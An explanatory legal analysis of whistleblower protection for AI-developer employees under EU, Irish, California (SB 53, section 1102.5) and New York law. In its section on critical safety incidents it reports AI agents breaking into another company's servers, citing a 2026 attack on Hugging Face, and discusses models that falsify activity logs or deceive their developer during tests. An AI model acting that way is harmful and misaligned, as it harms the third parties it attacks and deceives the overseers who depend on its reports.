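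The Dublin engineer can rely on the Irish Act because the report concerns a legal obligation and went to a relevant EU body. The Act applies even though managers in California decided to skip the test. The company has to prove it had another reason for the dismissal. An Irish tribunal can award up to five years' pay for unfair dismissal over a protected report, and a court can grant temporary relief in the meantime. Koivula and Koch add that a person who works in the EU is covered even under a non-EU contract, so the company could not avoid Irish law by writing Californian law into the agreement.

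Shares may be harder to recover. AI developers often pay engineers partly in equity, which the American parent company may grant under a plan governed by American law. If the parent cancels the Dublin engineer's shares because of the report, that is the kind of financial loss the Directive forbids. But the engineer might have to pursue the claim against a company outside Ireland, in a court that does not apply the Directive.

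The San Francisco engineer has no claim under the Irish Act or Article 87. Koivula and Koch believe that someone outside the EU is covered if EU law governs their employment contract. That might help an employee on temporary transfer from Dublin, but not an engineer the American company hired in California under a local contract. Employers in California can generally dismiss an employee for any reason the law does not forbid, so this engineer needs an American law that forbids dismissal for reporting to the AI Office.

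California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The AI Act is an EU law, so section 1102.5 doesn't cover a report that shows only a breach of the Act's Article 55.

Skipping the test may also violate California's SB 53 if the company is a large frontier developer and promised the test in its published safety framework. The engineer could then argue that the report to Brussels disclosed a violation of a state statute, even if the report mentioned only the AI Act.

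The engineer would still have to show that the report went to a recipient the statute covers. Section 1102.5 protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" but doesn't specify whether a foreign authority counts. A Californian court might accept the European Commission as a government agency, but it would be risky for an employee to rely on that. It would be safer to report the breach of state law to California's Attorney General as well, although the company might then argue that it dismissed the engineer only because of the report to the Commission.

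US federal law probably adds little protection. AIWI suggests that American insiders may qualify for protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, and advises them to consult a lawyer. Their report would need a link to securities law, for example that the company had misled investors about safety testing. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the main protection in the SEC's whistleblower programme applies only to people who have reported to the SEC, so a report to the AI Office alone would not qualify.

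According to Digital Watch, Koch compares the AI Office to American regulators, which also accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them. The problem is particularly serious for AI because several of the largest developers are based in California. The people who know most about a skipped test may therefore be the ones EU law cannot protect, and anonymity may be their best defence.

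### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice could in principle reach the engineer in San Francisco. It is a voluntary document, published in July 2025, that GPAI providers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, for models with systemic risk, asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of what indicates one. Two of them concern whistleblowers:

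- the company tells its staff about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for example on its website;
- the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the competent authorities information about systemic risks that they learned through their work for it and have reasonable grounds to believe.

The second example is broader than the Directive in some respects. It concerns systemic risks, so the reporter doesn't have to identify a breach of the law, and it doesn't require them to work in the EU.

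However, it is a weak promise. A draft from March 2025 contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers and to tell them every year about any mailbox the AI Office set up for their reports. In the final version, non-retaliation is only one example of a healthy risk culture, and the examples are joined by "and/or", so a company could claim to have such a culture without meeting all of them.

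The Code also gives employees no right to compensation. If a signatory dismissed the San Francisco engineer, the AI Office could ask whether the company was following the Code and could treat the dismissal as a sign of poor risk management, but it couldn't award the engineer lost wages. If the company's published policy promised not to retaliate, the engineer might be able to rely on it in a California court, though that claim would depend on California contract and employment law.

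According to Soares, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the whistleblower provisions. A Meta engineer in California therefore cannot rely on the Code, while a colleague in Dublin can rely on the Irish Act whether or not Meta signs.

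## Where can an employee report in California, and about what?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code. Under that section, an employee may report to the Attorney General, a "federal authority", anyone with authority over the employee, or any covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. California has no counterpart to the AI Office's tool, which lets AI workers write to the Office and answer its questions through a secure inbox.

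SB 53 protects two kinds of reports by covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report that the developer has violated the law's transparency rules. They may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Other employees can report violations under section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute, but it does not protect reports of a danger that involves no violation of law.

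### The Attorney General's hotline

SB 53 lets covered employees use a hotline that the Attorney General already ran for every industry, and did not create a new form or office for these reports. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires the hotline to take calls from anyone with information about possible violations of state or federal law, or about a company's breach of its duties to shareholders, investors or employees. The number is 1-800-952-5225, according to a notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations. Contractors can call it too, but without the protection that employees have.

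The hotline takes calls about every kind of wrongdoing, and the Attorney General must refer each one to "the appropriate government authority" for review and possible investigation. For a violation of SB 53, that authority is presumably the Attorney General's own office, because nobody else can sue under the Act. It is less clear who should receive a call about a danger that breaks no law. The hotline statute sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require anyone to tell the caller what happened.

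It is also unclear how many people are available to read these reports. The state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, asked for $4.3 million to carry out new legislative mandates, including SB 53 oversight and enforcement, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. The department planned to start hiring once it had the money. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the state's report on frontier AI, told CalMatters (2025) that SB 53's effectiveness would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources.

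In SB 53, "Attorney General" means California's Attorney General. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) finds it unclear whether the term means the state or federal one, but Section 1107.1 sends covered employees to the state hotline, and SB 53 requires the Attorney General to report to the state Legislature on what they say. The law also covers reports to a federal authority, which would include the US Attorney General.

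### How confidential the state must keep a report

During the "initial review" of a call to the hotline, the Attorney General, or the agency that receives the referral, must keep the information confidential, including the caller's identity and the employer's name. The Institute for Law & AI says that the channels to the Attorney General and OES have no anonymity or confidentiality requirements, which is too strong for the hotline.

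But the duty is narrow. The statute doesn't define the initial review or specify what happens to the caller's name afterward. It also refers only to calls, so an employee who sends a letter can't be sure of the same treatment.

SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, the law that lets people request documents from state agencies. A journalist or the employer therefore cannot use that Act to force the state to release a report. The exemption does not forbid officials to share a report, and SB 53 expressly allows the Attorney General or OES to send employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the listed risks do not include revealing the employee's identity.

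A caller therefore has a legal right to confidentiality at first, but no guarantee that it will last. Someone who isn't a covered employee is in a slightly worse position, because SB 53's exemption doesn't mention their reports and they would have to rely on the Public Records Act's general exemption for the Attorney General's complaint and investigation files.

### What counts as a federal authority

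SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority". The term probably includes federal regulators and law enforcement agencies such as the FBI, but Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI question whether it includes members of Congress. Unlike SB 53, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law that protects whistleblowers at listed companies, explicitly protects disclosures to members of Congress, as Luskin notes.

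An employee who gives evidence of a violation to a congressional committee has a better argument for protection, because section 1102.5 protects information given to a public body that is conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. This argument doesn't help a covered employee who wants to warn a senator about a danger that breaks no law. Telling the Attorney General or a federal agency first would be safer. But a federal agency may not be able to do much, because no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

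### The Office of Emergency Services

Companies report critical safety incidents to OES, and SB 53 also required OES to give the public a way to report them. In late January 2026, the official system was not ready and the OES website offered only contact details, according to a *Today's General Counsel* article republished by Mondaq. The OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* now links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can "confidentially submit" reports.

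A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. OES must review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public, but it has no duty to reply.

An employee can use the portal as a member of the public, but may not have legal protection for doing so. OES is not one of the recipients listed in section 1107.1. Section 1102.5 protects reports to any government agency, but only if they are about violations. A critical safety incident is not in itself a violation, although the company's failure to report it is.

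Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that it lost control of a model and that one person was injured as a result, with no further danger to anyone. It has 15 days to report this. An employee who tells OES on 4 March has described an incident but not a broken rule, so section 1102.5 may not apply. If the developer still hasn't reported the incident by 17 March, the employee can report the missed deadline to OES or the Attorney General.

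The employee would also need reason to believe that the company had not filed a report, and the law gives staff no access to its filings. Even if OES had received no report, that would not prove a violation. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law does not specify which authority, and the police might be more suitable than OES, although summaries of the law often name OES as the recipient. OES may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, which might not require any report to California.

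The division between the two offices creates extra work for the state. If a tester tells the Attorney General that a company hid an incident, the Attorney General has to ask OES whether it received a report. OES also receives large developers' summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A tester may know that a summary leaves out a bad result, but the Attorney General's staff would have to get the summary from OES to check. SB 53 allows the two offices to share reports of incidents and reports from covered employees, but it doesn't require them to.

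### The anonymous process inside the company

The California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025) requires large frontier developers to run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees can report on the same subjects as they can to the Attorney General, but they need only a good-faith belief that the information points to a violation or a danger. Protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause" for the belief, a higher standard.

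The company must update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. Since the reporter is anonymous, the company needs a two-way messaging system, such as an online inbox. No state authority has a comparable duty to keep an employee informed.

The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A board that would otherwise have seen only the published results could then learn about a skipped test. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, though the law doesn't forbid it.

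The statute also doesn't specify who should run the process. The Institute for Law & AI worries that a company could give it to its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or to an executive whom employees might want to report. It adds that companies could often work out who sent a report, especially if few employees are eligible to use the process, and that the law doesn't explicitly prohibit them from trying.

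### Which violations an insider could notice

Some of SB 53's duties apply to all frontier developers and others only to large ones. An employee can report a breach of any of these duties, although the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

| Duty | Who has it | What an employee might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the published safety framework | Large developers | The team skipped a promised test or left model weights poorly secured |
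| Publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Large developers | Managers loosened a capability threshold without announcing it |
| Publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers | Customers received a heavily retrained model with no new report |
| Include summaries of risk assessments and their results in that report | Large developers | The summary leaves out the test that went badly |
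| Send OES summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Nobody sent the latest summary |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Managers decided to keep an incident quiet |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | A public statement describes safeguards that engineers never built |
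| Avoid such statements about compliance with the framework | Large developers | The company says it followed its testing plan, but it did not |
| Redact published documents only for permitted reasons, such as trade secrets or security | All frontier developers | A redaction hides an embarrassing result |

A developer can break several of these rules in one incident. If a large developer skips a promised biological-weapons test and then claims to have completed its testing, it has breached its framework and probably also made a false statement. The company has a defence to the false-statement charge if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable, for example because its writer relied on a mistaken internal report.

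An employee has much less to report if the company's framework is vague. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights, but it does not require any particular test. If the company never promised to run the biological-weapons test, skipping it would not break the framework, and an employee who reported it would probably have to show that the release was dangerous.

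### When a danger is catastrophic enough

A danger qualifies only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The employee must therefore link it to a single incident with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, and to one of three listed causes: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control.

Suppose testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and managers plan to release the model without safeguards. A covered employee could reasonably believe that an attack with the pathogen would seriously harm more than 50 people, so the employee's report should qualify. It would probably not qualify if the model only repeated instructions available in published papers, because the definition excludes information publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

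Whether a cyberattack risk meets the definition depends largely on how independently the model acts. An agent that could disable a city's hospitals without human supervision would meet it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the same attack does not qualify if a criminal directs it, however many people die. It would be a borderline case if a criminal started the agent and then left it unattended.

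The figures also produce some odd results. An incident that seriously injures 51 people is large enough to count, even though one that kills 50 isn't. A model that contributes to hundreds of deaths may fall outside the definition if no single incident is large enough. A model that could by itself steal $2 billion from banks would pose a catastrophic risk, but an employee might still struggle to show a danger to "public health or safety", which section 1107.1 also requires. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion threshold.

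The definition excludes some harms at any scale, including disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage, according to CalMatters. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin considers this exclusion a mistake and cites the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but seriously harmed people's health.

Employees can report some problems before any harm occurs, such as a false safety statement. The statute uses its list of critical safety incidents to define who is a covered employee and what companies must report. Critics sometimes make the law sound narrower than it is. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* treats the list as the things employees may report, and claims that, apart from predicted catastrophes, they are protected only after someone has been hurt.

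Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the same publication that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, not proof. But she is partly right, because an employee with a worrying test result must still connect it to a single event with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in losses.

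### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice. The Business and Professions Code definition determines what companies must report, and the Labor Code definition helps determine which employees are covered. Companies must report the theft of model weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Labor Code definition also includes cases that result in property damage or loss. It covers smaller foundation models too, whereas companies need only report incidents involving models above the 10^26 threshold.

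If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the company has no duty to tell OES, and an employee cannot report the company for failing to do so. The employee could still report that the company broke the security promises in its framework. A covered employee could also report a catastrophic danger if the thieves might use the model to make a weapon, since the definition of catastrophic risk includes how a developer stores its models.

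Loss of control also counts as a critical safety incident only if it injures at least one person, so an agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone has not caused one under this category. SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI then asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists no amendment to SB 53 among the notable bills signed by the end of September, though its list is not complete.

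Deception is the only category that requires a material increase in catastrophic risk rather than actual harm. A model that falsifies its activity logs during ordinary research could meet this test. If it did so in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, the company would not have to report it. That exception does not seem to cover evaluations of something else, such as programming skill. An employee who saw a model deceive its developer during a programming test might have an incident to report, if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

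### The annual reports from 2027

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report on the reports received from covered employees. SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to publish it, although reports to the Legislature are normally public.

The information must be anonymised and aggregated, and must not compromise a covered employee's confidentiality, a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. There are so few frontier developers that even a short description of a case could identify the company or the employee. If only a few people have reported, the Attorney General may publish little more than the number of reports.

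That number will also leave out many reports. It covers only those that the Attorney General has reviewed since the previous report, so it won't include tips still waiting for review. It also won't include reports made to federal authorities or through a company's internal process. It need not include reports from employees who are not covered, such as an engineer outside the safety team who noticed a false statement.

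OES must produce a similar annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters notes that the report will not identify the models involved.

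## Who is protected from retaliation in California, and how strongly?

In California, any employee of an AI developer can claim protection from retaliation under section 1102.5 for reporting a violation, but only covered employees can claim it under section 1107.1 for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. A covered employee who reports a violation can rely on both sections, because the remedies in section 1107.1 add to those in other state laws. Contractors generally cannot use either section.

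### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 defines covered employees by their responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't specify how much of a person's job this responsibility must make up, or whether the job description must mention it.

The Institute for Law & AI describes a broad reading and a narrow one. Under the broad reading, a substantial share of a developer's staff could qualify. The Labor Code counts unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to a loss of property, so anyone who works on information security is arguably responsible for addressing that risk. Under the narrow reading, only the safety team qualifies, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute thinks that the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that courts may have to decide.

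The text supports a fairly broad reading because it includes people who manage or address risks as well as those who assess them, which suggests that legislators weren't thinking only of testers. But an employer could reply that legislators limited the protection to covered employees late in the bill's passage, and that this change would achieve little if nearly everyone qualified. A security engineer who protects the model weights therefore has a good argument for being covered, while someone who maintains the payroll system has a very weak one.

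The definition also leaves out some people well placed to notice a false document. As the Institute points out, covered employees may report any breach of SB 53's transparency rules, but the staff responsible for complying with those rules are not necessarily covered. For example, an employee who compiles the public report on a new model might see a manager remove a bad result from it. If that employee has no role in managing incidents, only section 1102.5 applies.

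A developer's own notices may help to show who qualifies. SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying notices at work and giving equivalent ones to new and remote staff, or by sending every covered employee a written notice each year and making sure they acknowledge it. A company that chooses the second option has to decide who should get the notice, so someone who has acknowledged one can argue that the company treated them as covered. People who never received a notice may still qualify, because the company's choice of recipients does not change the legal definition.

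### When an honest belief is not enough

The anonymous internal process requires only good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. The Institute points out that an employee could therefore use the process as the law intends and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and punished them. This could happen to a tester who sincerely believes a rumour that a model has escaped its controls, and reports it without checking logs that the whole team can read.

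The gap between reasonable cause and a good-faith belief is probably small for people who have seen the evidence themselves. An employee can have reasonable cause and still be wrong, and the Institute considers the standard friendly to whistleblowers. Section 1102.5, which applies to every industry in California, also requires reasonable cause, though Luskin objects that SB 53 departs from standard whistleblower law by demanding more than a good-faith belief. The unusual part of SB 53 is its catastrophic-risk threshold.

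The company doesn't have to let employees outside the covered group use the internal process. If it does, the Institute expects section 1102.5 to protect their reports of violations, because the people who receive those reports have authority to investigate.

### How a retaliation claim works

In a hypothetical case, a covered employee tells the Attorney General on 1 March that the company skipped a promised test. The company dismisses the employee on 20 May, and the employee sues.

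The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. It doesn't have to be the main reason. Emails in which managers complained about the report would help a lot. The statute clumsily calls the contributing factor "an activity proscribed by this section", although the section proscribes retaliation and protects reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill, paraphrases this as "protected activity", which is the only reading that makes much sense.

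The company must then prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. It needs clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than the employee had to meet. The company might succeed if it had decided in February to close the employee's whole team, but it would probably fail if it started to record complaints about the employee's attitude in March.

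Claims under section 1102.5 follow the same steps. Smith (2026), a California employment lawyer, explains that the state Supreme Court settled a long dispute about this in 2022 by rejecting a tougher test borrowed from discrimination cases. Under that test, employees had to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext.

SB 497, in force since January 2024, created a presumption of retaliation, which the employer can rebut, if an employer takes action against an employee within 90 days of protected activity. The dismissal on 20 May came 80 days after the report, so it would fall within that period.

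Which whistleblowers can use the presumption is less clear. The California Public Agency Labor & Employment Blog attributes it to amendments to three sections of the Labor Code, including section 1102.5. But the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* links it to action "prohibited by this section", apparently section 98.6, a general ban on retaliation. Section 98.6 also covers conduct that section 1102.5 protects, so an employee who reports a violation can probably use the presumption. Section 1107.1 has no presumption of its own, so a covered employee who reports only a danger that breaks no law may have to prove the link between the report and the employer's action without one.

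Lawsuits can take years, so the employee can ask a court for a temporary order, such as one that gives them their job back while the case continues. The court needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke section 1107.1. It must also consider how far the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. This could matter a lot in a small safety team, where everyone would know about the dismissal. An appeal doesn't suspend the order, but the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. According to the Institute, employees who report violations of SB 53 under section 1102.5 can seek similar orders.

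An employee who wins can ask the court to make the company pay their attorney's fees. Section 1102.5 has allowed this since 2021, and Smith believes it made many good claims worth bringing. Employees also have one year to complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces the Labor Code. Luskin criticises SB 53 for not setting its own time limit for lawsuits, which leaves employees to work out which general limit applies.

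### What an employee can recover

Section 1107.1 expressly mentions only court orders and attorney's fees. Luskin notes that it doesn't list back pay, restored benefits, or compensatory and punitive damages, and expects this to cause further litigation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's advice to employers, nevertheless warns that covered employees can seek damages for any harm they suffer. The Institute also expects damages to be available.

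Damages are more certain under section 1102.5. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide to California employment law, confirms that an employer who breaches that section owes damages and a civil penalty of $10,000. An employee who can describe the problem as a violation should therefore do so, even if they also qualify as a covered employee.

The Institute calls the $10,000 penalty for retaliation "meagre" beside the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year takes in $10,000 in less than eleven minutes. The higher penalty applies when a large developer breaks its framework, makes a false statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident, but not when it retaliates. A developer that promised in its framework not to retaliate would arguably break the framework by dismissing a whistleblower,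 but SB 53 doesn't require that promise.

The comparison understates what retaliation could cost a company. According to FindLaw's text of section 1102.5, the $10,000 penalty goes to the employee on top of other remedies. An AI engineer's lost salary and shares could be worth far more, so a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the penalty. But the company pays damages only if the employee sues and then wins or settles. The penalty also applies only to breaches of section 1102.5, so someone who reported a danger that broke no law might not receive it.

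An employee's shares could be the largest part of a claim. The San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 doesn't mention the cancellation of equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened for employees who refused to sign. If a developer cancelled an employee's shares because of a report, a court would probably treat that as retaliation, since the law doesn't limit retaliation to particular acts. Shares in a private company are hard to value, though, so a temporary order that kept the employee in the job might be more useful than damages if the shares would otherwise stop vesting.

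Luskin also observes that SB 53 allows arbitration agreements, under which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. Arbitrators' decisions set no precedent, so if most claims go to arbitration, other employees may wait years to find out who is a covered employee.

A dismissed employee may also have a claim under common law, the rules that judges have developed, because California courts allow employees to sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. Luskin thinks this gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's "near impossible burdens", but finds it unclear whether the remedies that SB 53 preserves include common-law claims. An engineer outside the group SB 53 covers would have the most reason to bring this claim after reporting a danger that broke no law, though the company would argue that legislators deliberately left such employees out.

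Section 1102.5 also protects some people whom section 1107.1 doesn't mention. As reproduced in Justia's *2015 California Code* (2015), it forbids employers to punish an employee for being a whistleblower's relative. The Institute criticises SB 53 for not covering relatives, since spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who used their rights in a previous job. A tester who reported one developer's violation and then joined another would be protected from retaliation by the new employer, which matters in an industry with so few leading companies.

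### The same tip from three people

Suppose an early test suggests that a large developer's model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The company skips the follow-up test and prepares to release the model. A safety evaluator, an engineer who builds the payment system for the company's app, and a contracted red-teamer (a tester who attacks a model to find weaknesses) each report this to the Attorney General. Their protection from retaliation depends partly on whether the company had promised the follow-up test in its safety framework.

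The safety evaluator is almost certainly a covered employee. If the company promised the test, the evaluator can rely on both sections. If it didn't, section 1107.1 still protects the report, provided the evaluator has reasonable cause to believe the release creates a specific and substantial danger. The early test result should help show reasonable cause.

For reports of violations, section 1102.5 applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", as quoted in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026). This rules out the argument that an evaluator who raises a bad result with a manager is just doing their job. Section 1107.1 has no such phrase, but the argument would still be weak there because the section protects disclosures to a person with authority over the employee.

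The payment engineer has good protection if the company broke its promise. Section 1102.5 gives the engineer the same burden of proof as the evaluator, along with attorney's fees and the penalty. If the company never promised the test, the engineer has no protection for reporting the danger alone, even with the same test result. The engineer could look for a violation, such as a public statement that misled people about the model's risks. Passing the result to a covered colleague might get the danger reported, but the engineer would have no clear protection for doing so.

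A red-teamer's protection depends on who employs them. A freelancer normally has no protection under either section. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, suggest that a good lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers certain contractors. The Institute thinks this argument could succeed for people on long, full-time contracts with one company. California defines employees broadly, and for most jobs the company has to prove that a worker is independent. That would be hard to prove for someone who tests the company's models all day under its managers' direction, and easier for a specialist who spends two weeks there and has other clients.

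Section 1102.5 should protect a red-teamer employed by an outside testing firm if that firm retaliates, because the law isn't limited to violations by the employee's own employer. It doesn't prevent the developer from ending its contract with the firm. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to make sure their contractors and service providers also follow the new rules, because California can treat two companies as joint employers of the same person. But if the only problem is a danger that breaks no law, the red-teamer has the least protection of the three, even if they ran the test that revealed it.

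### How legislators narrowed the bill

The red-teamer would have been better off under earlier versions of SB 53. In April 2025, the bill protected any employee of a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version that also covered outside organisations that help assess or manage catastrophic risks, and their staff.

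| | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who may report a danger | All | Covered employees |
| Outside risk assessors | Developers may not stop them from reporting | No protection |
| Danger they may report | A catastrophic risk | A "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries needed | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| What can cause them | An incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
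| Cyberattacks that count | Any that a model carries out or assists | Those without meaningful human oversight |

The final law is broader in one respect, in that it requires half as many victims. The July version barred developers from using contracts or policies to stop outside assessors from reporting, but the committee's summary lists no ban on retaliating against those assessors. A developer might still have been able to drop a testing firm that reported it.

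Most of the cuts came between 2 and 5 September, a few weeks before the governor signed the bill. In its second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee warned that red-teamers and auditors would have no protection. Its list of major changes omits the new provision limiting protection to employees in safety roles, which affected many more of the developers' own staff.

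There was little time to examine these changes. The committee noted that some advocates might not have been able to update their positions because the amendments had gone into print late the previous week. At the hearing, the chair allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the whistleblower amendments. Senator Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name those involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from organisations and companies but no direct communications with the senator. Wiener's staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which later supported the bill. None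 of this shows who wrote the new definition. But Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group still objected after the changes. They argued that existing law already covered AI, that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion, and that people could disagree about what counts as a substantial danger. Section 1102.5 already protected employees who reported violations, but it did not protect an employee who reported a dangerous release that broke no law.

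### Was the narrow group a reasonable compromise?

Gandhi defends the result as a balance. He argues that if too many people can claim protection, more of them may use it unfairly against companies, and that developers have legitimate trade secrets to protect. The Institute sees another advantage because people responsible for critical safety incidents are likely to understand the risks and send better-informed reports. The Attorney General's staff would also have fewer mistaken warnings to check.

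Both arguments are weaker than they first appear. Section 1107.1 protects reports to authorities and people inside the company, so it doesn't entitle anyone to publish trade secrets. The reasonable-cause requirement already denies protection to people without good grounds for their belief. The claim about expertise doesn't justify leaving out contracted evaluators, who may know as much about a model's dangers as the developer's own safety staff.

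The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that those laws cover contractors as well as employees, and reports of safety hazards as well as violations. Protecting reports about safety practices that may be legal, which Wiener had called "a very bold new step," was new for California's general whistleblower law but had existed for years in other safety-critical industries. The newspaper goes too far, though, when it describes SB 53 as excluding thousands of lower-level staff, because they can still report violations under section 1102.5. Contractors lost the most in September, along with employees outside safety work who learn of a lawful danger.

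Ganz, who leads whistleblowing research at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and Koch make the more basic criticism that SB 53 makes individual employees responsible for warning about specific dangers from released models, when companies should have to do it. They say a developer that has published its risk summary doesn't have to report the details of each risk or update the assessment when it discovers a new one. An employee who knows about the new risk must decide whether to endanger their career by reporting it, and may not know whether the law covers them.

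They suggest California could correct this without a new law, because they believe OES can specify the details of the assessments that companies must make. SB 53 does not clearly give OES that power. According to the Assembly committee, OES sets up channels for reports and decides whether to accept equivalent federal rules, while developers write their own frameworks. Requiring companies to report specific dangers would therefore probably take an amendment, and in November 2025 Wiener said he had no plans to update the law.

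## Which other authorities take reports about AI developers?

New York invites tips from AI workers and protects them mostly through an old law that covers every industry. Illinois has passed rules for AI developers that take effect in January 2027. No US federal agency runs a channel for AI safety, and no British regulator appears to, so employees reporting to either government have to fit their reports to what an existing authority covers.

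### New York's call for tips

On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct by companies that develop AI, according to Gurrieri's *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (2026). She very probably directed them to the whistleblower portal that her office launched in October 2019 for complaints about any industry, which Maimin and McGee describe in *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal* (2019). However, Our Town Downtown, a Manhattan newspaper, and Mondaq both report that her office opened a new portal for these reports.

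When it launched, the New York attorney general's whistleblower portal accepted anonymous reports. FindKnowDo's *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"* describes how a reporter downloads Tor, a browser that hides the user's internet address, connects to the portal and uploads the complaint with any files. A unique code then lets the reporter exchange messages with the attorney general's office. This resembles the AI Office's secure inbox and has no equivalent in California's telephone hotline.

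New York Attorney General Letitia James asked for information about "dangerous and potentially illegal activity", as quoted in The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), but she can sue only over violations of law. Until the end of 2026, those must be violations of laws that weren't written for AI safety. Mondaq lists the SHIELD Act, a state law that requires companies to keep personal data reasonably secure, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Her office also has broad authority over privacy, fraud and deceptive business practices.

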